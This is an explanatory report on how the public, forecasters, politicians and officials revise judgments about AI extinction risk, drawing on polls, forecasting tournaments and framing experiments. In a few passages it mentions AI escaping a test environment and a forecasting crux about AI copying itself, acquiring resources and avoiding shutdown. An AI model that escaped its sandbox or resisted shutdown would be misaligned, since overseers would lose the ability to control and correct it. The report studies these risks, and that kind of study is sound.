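More than four in ten conservatives were still concerned about the end of humanity after the subject had become more political. If conservatives had come to dismiss the danger because of their political identity, we would expect that share to have fallen. They may have kept their first view while liberals changed theirs, but the share would also be the same if a fifth of conservatives had become worried and another fifth had stopped worrying.

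### Whether the worry lasted

By early December 2026, no pollster appears to have published a repeat of a September question about extinction, so nobody can yet say whether that worry held, rose or fell. An October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found that most Americans still had a poor opinion of AI a month after the warnings, but its question differed from all the September ones. On 5 November, YouGov repeated its question about AI's effects on society, *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026). The results can be compared with April, when 46% expected negative effects, but seven months of news separate the two polls, so we couldn't tell from even a large difference how much the September warnings contributed.

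With real events, it is hard to tell whether people's later opinions come from their first reaction or from later news. In the framing experiments, researchers could end participants' exposure to the news by sending them home. After September 2026 there was more to read about AI every week, and someone worried in November may have forgotten Coxon and be thinking of a story from the day before. If her worry had faded, a reassuring report could equally be the cause. Comparing people who followed the September news with people who didn't would not solve the problem, because people choose their own news.

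If the worry did last, it would differ from lasting worry about the drone that never attacked its operator, because nobody has withdrawn the September warnings. Suppose a reader thought an AI catastrophe 10% likely on 7 September. She knows that one of a large AI company's many researchers might resign in alarm even if the danger were small, but she guesses that such a resignation is twice as likely if the danger is real. By Bayes' rule, a resignation should raise her estimate to about 18%, and it should still be 18% in December unless she learns something that weakens the evidence. Drifting back to 10% as the headlines disappeared would be a mistake. Moving to 60% in September would have been an overreaction, and staying there would prolong the error. A poll that counts concerned people would not show whether their concern was justified or an overreaction.

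National polls also can't show whether people's first reactions lasted, because each poll interviews different people. In both November 2023 and April 2026, 18% were very concerned about extinction, but they may not be the same Americans. To find out, a pollster has to interview the same people repeatedly, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania already does for its questions on AI. It interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and reached 1,241 of them again in June and July, before Coxon resigned. If the center interviews them again, and once more some months later, it could see how many of those who became more worried in the autumn remained so.

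## Experts who debated AI risk for weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has run two studies that each followed a group of people through weeks of debate about AI risk. The participants were specialists and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments). Most had already thought about the future of AI, so the studies show how much existing opinions change when people have plenty of time and a good reason to listen to the other side. They do not measure first reactions to AI risk news.

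### Four months of persuasion in 2022

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, first in private and then in teams that argued online. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the organizers paid the winners cash prizes.

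At the start of the debate, AI specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 0.5%. By the end, the specialists' estimate was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gives these numbers in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024).

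The specialists' estimate halved, but Karger puts little weight on this as evidence of persuasion. The drop is statistically significant by the usual test only if we treat the forecasts as independent, and the participants had spent months talking to each other. The specialists may also have been reassured by news that more people were working on AI safety. The superforecasters moved slightly further from the specialists' view. The specialists' estimate was 12 times the superforecasters' at the start and about 8 times at the end. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's view.

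Karger remembers some unproductive exchanges. A specialist would base a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion is not evidence. In other exchanges, someone pointed out a fact that a teammate had overlooked, and the teammate changed the forecast.

Karger and colleagues suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and more freely when nobody could soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also expected other people's long-range forecasts to be higher than they were.

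The extreme long-range forecasts are weak evidence for this explanation, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous in 2060 has no reason to make unusual forecasts for 2024. The overestimates are stronger evidence, because they suggest that the worried participants were used to being around people who give high estimates.

### Eight weeks with the other side

Critics of the tournament said that discussion had tailed off and that the superforecasters may never have absorbed the arguments for worrying about AI. Partly to test these criticisms, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

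The team recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the team expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended many of the concerned group.

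The sceptics read essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from organizations such as Google DeepMind. Everyone argued on an online forum and had a video call every two weeks with an opponent, in which both had to summarize the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The team defined this as human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

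| Estimated chance by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics put in far more hours than the concerned group, but their estimates moved in no clear direction. Five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one made a change only to correct a typing error. In the concerned group, six lowered their estimates and nobody raised them.

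Three of those six credited events outside the study. OpenAI had recently released GPT-4, and governments and the public were starting to take the danger seriously. One participant went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason. Of the other three, one cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared, one now thought it more likely that AI would take over without causing a catastrophe of this kind, and one gave no reason. These people could still respond to reassuring news despite their alarm about AI.

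Arithmetic partly explains the sceptics' lack of movement. A consistent forecaster's estimate today equals the average of the estimates she expects to hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. If she says 0.1% now, she can't expect more than a one in ten chance of later saying 1%, because a bigger chance would already put today's estimate above 0.1%. A sceptic could therefore listen carefully and still expect to finish close to where she began. A forecaster at 25% could consistently expect a much larger change, such as an equal chance of ending up at 1% or 49%.

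Scholars who disagree about ordinary scientific questions don't often convert each other either. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 people who had taken part in 13 joint projects between scholars who disagreed. About a third said they had changed their beliefs, about a quarter said they had not, and the rest gave mixed answers. One said of people's minds, "They just open them a little wider." These scholars may have been unusually open-minded, since all of them had finished or nearly finished their projects. They could also run experiments on what divided them. Nobody can run an experiment on whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100, so we should expect people to change their beliefs less on that question.

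### Why 80 hours did not close the gap

The team considered four explanations for the disagreement.

Rosenberg and colleagues report moderate evidence against the explanation that the two sides disagreed because they had not engaged with each other or understood each other's arguments. At the end of the study, the team asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists matched well. Both groups wrote, for example, that the sceptics' case rests on how many things would have to go wrong, how hard it is to kill everyone and how theoretical the argument for danger is. The team accepts that a person can summarize an argument without understanding it deeply, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

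One concerned participant gave "Extinction looks conjunctive" as a good argument for the sceptics and "Non-extinction looks conjunctive" as a good argument for worry. An outcome is conjunctive if several things must all happen to produce it, which usually makes it unlikely. The two sides could agree on that rule and still disagree about whether it is disaster or survival that requires several things to happen.

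Another possibility was that the two sides expected different things to happen by 2030. To test this, the team and the participants collected about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. They turned the best ideas into forecasting questions, and participants estimated how likely each event was and how high the risk would be if it happened.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. In the interview, Karger said the sceptics gave the event about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%. If it did not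 happen, their estimate should fall only to about 0.09%. As far as these questions can measure, most of the disagreement is therefore not about the next few years. The team did not ask how people would respond if several surprising things happened together.

The two groups also found different questions most informative. For the concerned group, these were mostly about whether researchers can align AI with human wishes, and for the sceptics, they were about lethal technologies and AI that seeks power in harmful ways. Learning about AI's near-term economic effects, a favourite subject of public debate, would not have changed either group's views much.

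Rosenberg and colleagues found more support for their third explanation, that the groups expect different things in the long run. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100 (90% for sceptics, 88% for the concerned). But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the concerned saw a 40% chance. These estimates are close partly because the question was broader and also counted the loss of half the population and a steep fall in human well-being.

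The fourth explanation, which also had substantial support, was that the two groups see the world differently in ways that go beyond AI. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned that the arrival of humans led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents, and that a more intelligent newcomer could do the same to us. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use for forecasting.

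### First reactions, starting assumptions and social ties

Neither study measured how participants felt about AI or recorded what they thought when they first heard about its dangers. Participants' views may not have changed because their first reactions stuck, but reasonable differences in starting assumptions or the influence of the people around them could explain this equally well.

A first reaction is the hardest of these explanations to test. If the sceptics' low estimates came from a general feeling of calm about AI, we might expect them to be calm about its whole future. But they gave a 30% chance to very bad outcomes over a thousand years, and one of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." This counts against that kind of general calm, but not against a more specific early impression, such as that extinction stories are science fiction. The concerned group could also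 have been frightened first and found the arguments later. The team chose people who already disagreed strongly, so the study began long after any first reactions.

Different starting assumptions can keep people in disagreement even if everyone reasons well. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% and a concerned participant at 25% both learn of evidence that is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the sceptic should move to 0.3% and the concerned participant to 50%. The gap between them roughly doubles, even though they agree on how strong the evidence is.

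Both starting assumptions are defensible, since most predictions of doom have been wrong and humans have wiped out other species. But other careful, well-informed people had reached very different estimates, and that alone should have brought the participants closer together if they had trusted each other's judgment as much as their own. They evidently lacked that trust, and some gave reasons. One sceptic complained that the concerned participants spent too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity".

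There is some evidence for that complaint. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the specialists and 9% of the superforecasters had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible and takes AI risk seriously. Superforecasters also had their own circles. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three of them declined to join because they thought the experts were wrong.

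Participants expected their peers' views to influence their own. In the 2023 study, one very informative crux for each group was whether people like them would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely to be a sensible use of information than a wish to fit in, since a trusted colleague who changes her mind has probably learned something. The forecasts can't show which explanation is right, because people would give the same answer whether they followed their friends out of loyalty or out of respect for their judgment.

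Starting assumptions seem to explain the most, since they account for both what participants said and what they agreed on. But participants may have picked up those assumptions from friends, or settled on ones that suited how they felt when they first heard the argument.

### Experts have feelings about their subjects

Direct evidence on experts' feelings comes from toxicology, an older field. In the 1990s Slovic and colleagues asked members of the British Toxicological Society to quickly rate 30 chemicals, such as benzene and aspirin, from bad to good. They then asked how risky exposure to each chemical would be at less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. Nearly all the chemicals should be safe at that dose, so the answers should hardly vary. Yet 95 of the 97 toxicologists judged the chemicals they disliked to be riskier, with a median correlation of −0.50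 between liking and risk.

Knowledge may explain part of this pattern. Benzene causes cancer, and regulators often assume that no dose of such a chemical is perfectly safe, so a toxicologist could reasonably dislike benzene and worry about a trace of it for the same reason. Knowledge is less likely to explain why nearly every toxicologist showed the pattern across such a mixed list.

Toxicologists' feelings go along with their estimates even though their field has a century of data, so the same is probably true of AI forecasters. But judgments of risk and benefit were much less closely linked among the AI academics in Brauner's German study than among the public, so expertise may weaken the influence of feelings without removing it.

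### How the question moves the number

Experts' estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others for the chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The median was 10%, though it should have been no higher than 5%, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

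The same survey shows a much larger effect on dates. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. Quoting only one of them can mislead readers about how soon AI researchers expect machines to outperform people.

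The tournament team tested several hundred members of the public to see how much their estimates depended on how they were asked. Asked in the ordinary way, they gave a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and a 5% chance of extinction from any cause. Both figures lie between those of the specialists and the superforecasters. The team then showed the same people the odds of some rare events, such as death from lightning (about 1 in 300,000), and asked again. The median answers fell to 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for any cause.

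The fall might mean that people say "2%" when they mean "very unlikely", and can give better estimates when they see examples of events with small probabilities. Or it could be anchoring in the strict sense. When the team removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest odds that remained. That looks like anchoring, but they may have only wanted to say that the risk was as low as the scale allowed.

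Examples can improve estimates of known risks. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. One person's guess doesn't show that examples help people in general, and there is no known figure for checking an estimate of extinction risk.

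As of September 2024, the team had not tested whether reference odds change the estimates of specialists or superforecasters. That experiment is the most likely to change how we interpret their disagreement. In 2023, the most worried sceptic's initial estimate was 30 million times the least worried sceptic's, so the sceptics may have meant little more than "small" by their figures. If reference odds moved experts as much as they moved the public, much of the gap between a 3% forecast and a 0.3% forecast could come from how the forecasters habitually use numbers.

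Estimates also depend on how catastrophe is defined. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks, and let them revise their ratings after seeing other people's. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current practices continue. One person could give both this answer and the tournament's much lower 3% by 2100 without contradiction, because "catastrophic" here covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to things such as democracy. Saeri and colleagues also warn that small changes to the wording of their scale could move individual risks across the 10% line.

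They also write in their introduction that forecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. That was the specialists' estimate, and the superforecasters' was about an eighth as high. A reader who first learns about the tournament there would think that forecasters see a modest danger, and would miss that the main result was the disagreement between the two groups.

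### How the forecasts turned out

Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the result that occurred.

| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
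| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters' median forecast for when AI would win the Olympiad gold medal was 2035, and the specialists' was 2030. AI reached that milestone in 2025.

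Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. In 2024 machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also stayed more expensive than either group forecast, and the specialists again missed by more. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. The AI results are therefore weaker evidence that specialists have better judgment in general, since some of them may just expect more from technology.

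Across all 38 questions that had resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Accuracy was also unrelated to how large people thought the long-term risks were, so we can't use short-term track records to settle the argument about extinction.

### Whether the surprise should change anyone's mind

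The superforecasters gave about a 10% chance to what AI achieved, and the specialists gave about 25%. If we treat the four results as one piece of evidence, because they all reflect the same rapid progress, they favour the specialists' view of AI progress by about 2.5 to 1. If the results were independent, we could multiply the four ratios to get about 65 to 1. The right figure is somewhere between the two, probably much closer to 2.5 to 1.

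How much that should change an estimate of extinction risk depends on why the estimate was low. Some sceptics in the 2023 study argued that AI won't become dangerous enough by 2100. They have a clear reason to raise their estimates, because AI has reached several milestones years before their fellow superforecasters expected. Others argued that killing everyone is extremely hard, and an AI winning a mathematics medal is little evidence against that. A sceptic who raised her estimate a lot after the Olympiad result would be reacting to the excitement as much as to the evidence, unless timing was the main reason for her doubts.

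The sceptics distrusted theory and said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. OpenAI's sandbox incident of 2026 is closer to that kind of evidence. But the crux in the 2023 study required an independent group to find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, and escaping from a test environment is only part of that. A sceptic could raise her estimate of the risk somewhat without treating the crux as settled.

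No one appears to have published new risk estimates from either study's participants, so we don't know whether the sceptics became more worried or the concerned became less so. The 2026 estimates collected by Saeri and colleagues can't answer this, because they come from different people who answered different questions. The next large group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. The institute could learn something sooner by asking the same 22 people the 2023 question again, along with which events since then had changed their views.

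## How politicians and officials revise a first judgment

A senator who has called AI a national emergency, or a presidential adviser who has called the alarm a panic, must change their mind in front of voters, reporters and rivals. This is more embarrassing than changing one's mind on a private forum, as forecasters can. But politicians also have staff and expert advisers, and weighing conflicting reports is part of their job, so they might revise a first judgment more readily than other people do.

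Political scientists and economists have given office-holders the kinds of problems that psychologists usually give to students. These experiments test related habits, such as misreading figures that contradict an existing attitude or changing a decision because of how the choice is worded. They don't follow anyone's first reaction to a news story.

### Danish councillors and unwelcome figures

Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, invited all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors to take a survey, and 954 did. The survey first asked whether public or private providers deliver better public services, a question that divides Danish politics. Later it showed invented satisfaction figures for two schools and asked which school performed better. The first had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied ones, and the second had 47 satisfied and 9 dissatisfied.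 The second school performed better, with 84% of its parents satisfied against 77% at the first.

Some councillors saw the schools labelled "A" and "B", while others saw one labelled "public" and one "private". A parallel experiment used road maintenance instead of schools. Without the political labels, 73 to 77% of councillors answered correctly, whatever they thought of private provision. With the labels, 84 to 98% of councillors whose attitudes most favoured the right answer found it, compared with 38 to 61% of those whose attitudes were most against it.

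The design of the task suggests how this happens. At a glance, 107 satisfied parents look better than 47, and only someone who works out the percentages will see the mistake. A councillor has little reason to check her first answer unless she dislikes it. On this explanation, the error is a first impression that she kept because she liked it. Baekgaard and colleagues did not test this directly, and they mention other explanations. For example, councillors might have drawn on what they knew about public schools, although the question told them to judge from the figures.

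A third experiment tested whether more evidence helps by showing councillors one, three or five rows of figures on patients' recovery after injuries, all pointing the same way. When the private provider was better, the gap in correct answers between the councillors most in favour of private provision and those most against it grew from 28 points with one row to 50 points with five. Most of the growth came from the supporters, who liked the answer and got it right more often as rows were added (77% with one row, 92% with five). The opponents' results hardly changed. When the public provider was better, the growth in the gap was not statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that more evidence failed to close the gap than that it reliably widens it.

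The researchers gave the same tasks to 1,006 members of the Danish public and found no significant difference between them and the councillors in how much attitudes affected the answers. The councillors' experience of reading official figures did not protect them from this effect.

In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, two of the researchers, Dahlmann and Petersen, still think that politicians eventually accept the evidence, because few in Denmark could stay credible while denying something unambiguous for years. An experiment that lasts a few minutes can't test that. Evidence about AI risk is also much less clear than two rows of satisfaction figures, so politicians can keep a mistaken view for longer without looking foolish.

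### Legislators, wording and old commitments

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave members of parliament (MPs) in Belgium, Canada and Israel the same decision problems as citizens. In one, the MP chooses how to respond to a deadly outbreak, either with a programme whose result is certain or with a gamble. Some MPs saw the results described as lives saved, others as lives lost. In another, a government loan programme has returned $50 million or $200 million less than promised, and officials ask for another $100 million to continue it. In a third, the MP chooses between two economic plans, one of which is already in place.

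The table uses estimates from the study's supporting materials.

| Problem | Choice | MPs | Citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak, described as lives saved | Take the gamble | 41% | 36% |
| Outbreak, described as lives lost | Take the gamble | 80% | 71% |
| Loan programme, $50 million short | Continue it | 86% | 72% |
| Loan programme, $200 million short | Continue it | 81% | 70% |
| Two economic plans | Keep the existing one | 67% | 64% |

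Wording shifted the MPs' choices by 39 points and the citizens' by 35, so the two groups were about equally open to framing. Sheffer and Loewen (2018), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, found that the same kind of wording also changed the choices of 440 local politicians in the United States. Officials may therefore prefer different AI policies depending on whether their first briefing describes the lives at stake or the lives AI could save.

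Sheffer and colleagues see the loan results as evidence that MPs are more prone than citizens to the sunk-cost fallacy, which means continuing something because of what one has already spent on it. The MPs were clearly keener than citizens to continue, but the fallacy predicts more support when more money has been lost, and the MPs' support was slightly lower in that case. The officials in the story also promised to recover both the shortfall and the new money, and MPs may trust such promises more than citizens do. Either way, an AI programme that legislators have started is likely to continue even when it disappoints.

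The result for the economic plans is less striking than the study's abstract suggests, because a three-point difference could be due to chance. Reminding MPs that an election was near and that reporters wanted an answer did not reliably change their decisions on the loans or the plans.

### Officials who read research

Civil servants and advisers write many of the briefings that politicians read. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied how such people revise their estimates, using World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops on evaluating aid programmes. Of the 526 eligible attendees, 162 completed the survey. They included government officials, aid agency staff and researchers. Each participant estimated a programme's effect by assigning probabilities to a range of possible results, read study findings, and then estimated the effect again.

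The government officials began by expecting larger effects than the researchers did, and were more certain of them, though they knew the programmes less well. All the groups then made similar mistakes. They revised their estimates more when findings were better than expected than when they were worse, and they paid too little attention to how precise the findings were. Together, these two habits could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than Bayes' rule would justify from the same starting point. Participants also ended up too certain: where the evidence justified a range of 10 points, they would typically give one of about 7.

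Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference between the groups in these mistakes, though the sample could be too small to detect a modest one. They suspect that officials and researchers disagree mainly because they have seen different evidence, not because they learn differently. That would make the first reports an official sees on a new subject especially important.

The good-news result is harder to apply to AI. If it holds there, a reassuring safety test would change officials' judgments more than an equally strong alarming one. But good news in the experiment meant that an aid programme was effective, and many participants worked on such programmes. An official whose job is to prevent disasters might respond more to the alarming test.

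### How a leader's first reaction can become fixed

Politicians made roughly the same mistakes as everyone else in these experiments, but they answered privately, and outside the laboratory their first reactions are often public.

Suppose a senator reads an alarming story about AI and says on television that evening that Congress must act. If she later learns that the story was exaggerated and says so, opponents will call her unreliable and allies who supported her will feel abandoned. In Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (2018), Sheffer and Loewen give an example from the Republican attempt to repeal Obamacare in 2017, when President Trump reportedly asked senators, "How can we not do this after promising it for years?"

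The senator's supporters learn from her what to think. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that most people build their opinions from the messages that reach them from politicians, experts and journalists. They resist a message mainly when they know enough to recognize that it comes from the other side. The people who follow politics most closely move furthest towards the shared view when leaders agree, and divide by party when leaders do.

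Suppose a senator says AI is dangerous, and a few weeks later a poll finds that her supporters are worried about it. Many of them got their worry from her, so if she takes the poll as a sign that she was right about the danger, she is counting her own opinion twice. The poll gives her no new evidence about AI, but it is still a good reason for her to act, since her job is to represent voters.

Politicians may misjudge what voters think. *Understanding and reducing biases in elite beliefs about the electorate* uses surveys of elected officials in Sweden and Switzerland to describe how representatives can assume the public shares their preferences. Sheffer and Loewen also mention an American study in which state and local politicians discounted the opinions of constituents who disagreed with them. An alarmed senator and a calm one could therefore each read the same mixed poll as support for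 their own view.

No one has traced this whole sequence for AI. The gap between liberals and conservatives widened before and during September 2026. Zaller's theory would predict this if leaders had divided, but the widening could have other causes.

Staff, hearings and expert advice can prompt a politician to revise a first judgment by bringing her information she did not look for. Officials seem to want this information. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran experiments measuring how much municipal officials in Brazil would pay to learn research findings, and Vivalt and Coville say the results show that policymakers value such evidence. But the people who write briefings have biases of their own, as the World Bank workshops showed. Hearings can also favour witnesses with a commercial interest. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, notes that Jensen Huang,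 the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was due before a Senate committee on 3 December after private briefings with two House committees.

Expertise can also make politicians less willing to listen. The dissertation *How to Represent* reports experiments in which Swedish representatives who knew more about a policy area were worse at voicing public preferences in it. It suggests that expertise made them overconfident, so they dismissed opinions they disagreed with.

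### Four public positions on AI in late 2026

The warnings of September 2026 forced several leaders to take a position within days. Their statements don't reveal what they felt, because a frightened politician can sound calm and an adviser can sound outraged when it is useful. The statements can show only whether a public position changed and what might have changed it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay published around 12 September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, calls for a slowdown. He says his company had tried to build carefully while competing, but writes that "over the last few months, I have become convinced" that reducing the risks requires slower progress. He attributes the change partly to the speed of AI's advance since the summer.

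His critics also pointed to a commercial interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A slowdown that every company had to follow could protect Anthropic's lead.

On 30 November Amodei became more specific, proposing five principles for legislation that include risk assessments, outside testing and a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Anthropic had also delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay slows the company down, so it is better evidence of real concern than an essay. But Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days before using a new model to help build the next, while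 Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. According to Parekh, the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors did not treat the plan as a heavy sacrifice.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, responded immediately to the first essay. On 13 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wanted product liability, rather than government approval, to discipline AI companies. The next day Sacks told CBS News (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026), "I think this is becoming a panic." In another interview that day, he opposed an industry-wide slowdown but accepted transparency rules and audits by truly independent firms, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Bloomberg. By 16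 September, he was suggesting that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose warning began the alarm, as Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

Sacks's policy hardly changed in those four days, but his explanation of the alarm became more hostile. He might have learned something about the resignation, or he might have found it easier to question the people raising the alarm than to question their warning. His acceptance of audits deserves more attention than his accusations because it conceded something to people he was arguing with.

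President Trump rejected a slowdown just as quickly. He told journalists at his Irish golf resort that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). On 14 September he denied that he was playing down the risk and wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres (ABC7 San Francisco, *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk*, 2026). He first cited competition between countries, then his opponents' motives. That same day Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would welcome a slower pace (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*, 2026), so the president was disagreeing with much of the industry he wanted to help. These remarks came within a week of Coxon's resignation, so they record a first public response. They don't show how advice or later events affected White House policy.

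**Bernie Sanders**, an independent senator from Vermont, took the opposite side. On 23 September he presented a bill that would ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and pause advanced AI until new safety rules exist (Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026)). It would also create a Cabinet-level department for AI (Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026)). Bills that large usually take more than two weeks to write, so he probably formed his view before the September warnings.

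Sanders still wanted the ban in early December, when he told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, quotes him admitting that experts' fears might be misplaced but adding, "I would rather be safe than sorry." That argument doesn't depend on a high estimate of the danger, so evidence that lowered the estimate a little would not refute it.

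Sanders also cited public support. Voters had just passed 46 of 47 local and state measures restricting data centres, and he called the result "an unmistakable message" to Congress. The votes clearly show opposition to data centres, but they are weak evidence of what voters think about superintelligence, because people oppose data centres for many reasons, including electricity bills and noise. This resembles the feedback described above, in which a leader reads public opinion as confirming a position he already held.

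The four men's interests could explain most of what they said, but each could also have been sincere. The most useful evidence of sincerity is what they said or did against their own interests, such as Amodei's training delay, Sacks's acceptance of audits and Sanders's admission that he might be wrong.

### Research on AI with lawmakers

Few researchers have run experiments on AI with legislators. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, emailed American state legislators about AI policy and found that stories engaged them about as well as expert information did. They measured interest in the emails, such as clicks on links, but not what lawmakers concluded. No published experiment appears to have tested how an alarming or calm first report about AI affects the way lawmakers or their staff judge later evidence.

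### Procedures that slow a first reaction down

Politicians and officials can't avoid first reactions, but they can organize their work so that a first reaction doesn't become the decision. Most of the evidence for doing this comes from subjects other than AI risk.

An official about to be briefed on a model that escaped its test environment could first write down how likely she thinks a serious loss of control is, and what the briefing would have to show to double that figure. Afterwards she can check whether her estimate changed, and whether it changed for the reason she named. Vivalt and Coville's participants gave estimates before and after reading evidence during breaks in a workshop, so the method is practical for busy people, but the study didn't test whether it improves judgment. The official should keep her first estimate private so that she feels free to change it.

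*Hiding the labels* has the most direct support, because in the Danish experiments political attitudes stopped affecting the answers once the words "public" and "private" were removed. Staff could remove the names of companies, parties and campaigners from an incident report before a committee rates how serious the incident was. The councillors who had been most misled would improve most, while those who had been right because they liked the answer would do a little worse. If the incident was famous, though, most readers would guess the company.

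Changing how a briefing presents evidence may help officials more than adding pages of it, which did not help the Danish councillors. Vivalt and Coville found that participants responded more sensibly to precision when given the number of people studied instead of the range of statistical uncertainty. An official may therefore learn more from "The model did this in 2 of 20 tests" than from "10%, with wide uncertainty". Vivalt and Coville also cite studies in which group deliberation, summaries that pool many studies, and training in statistics had some success.

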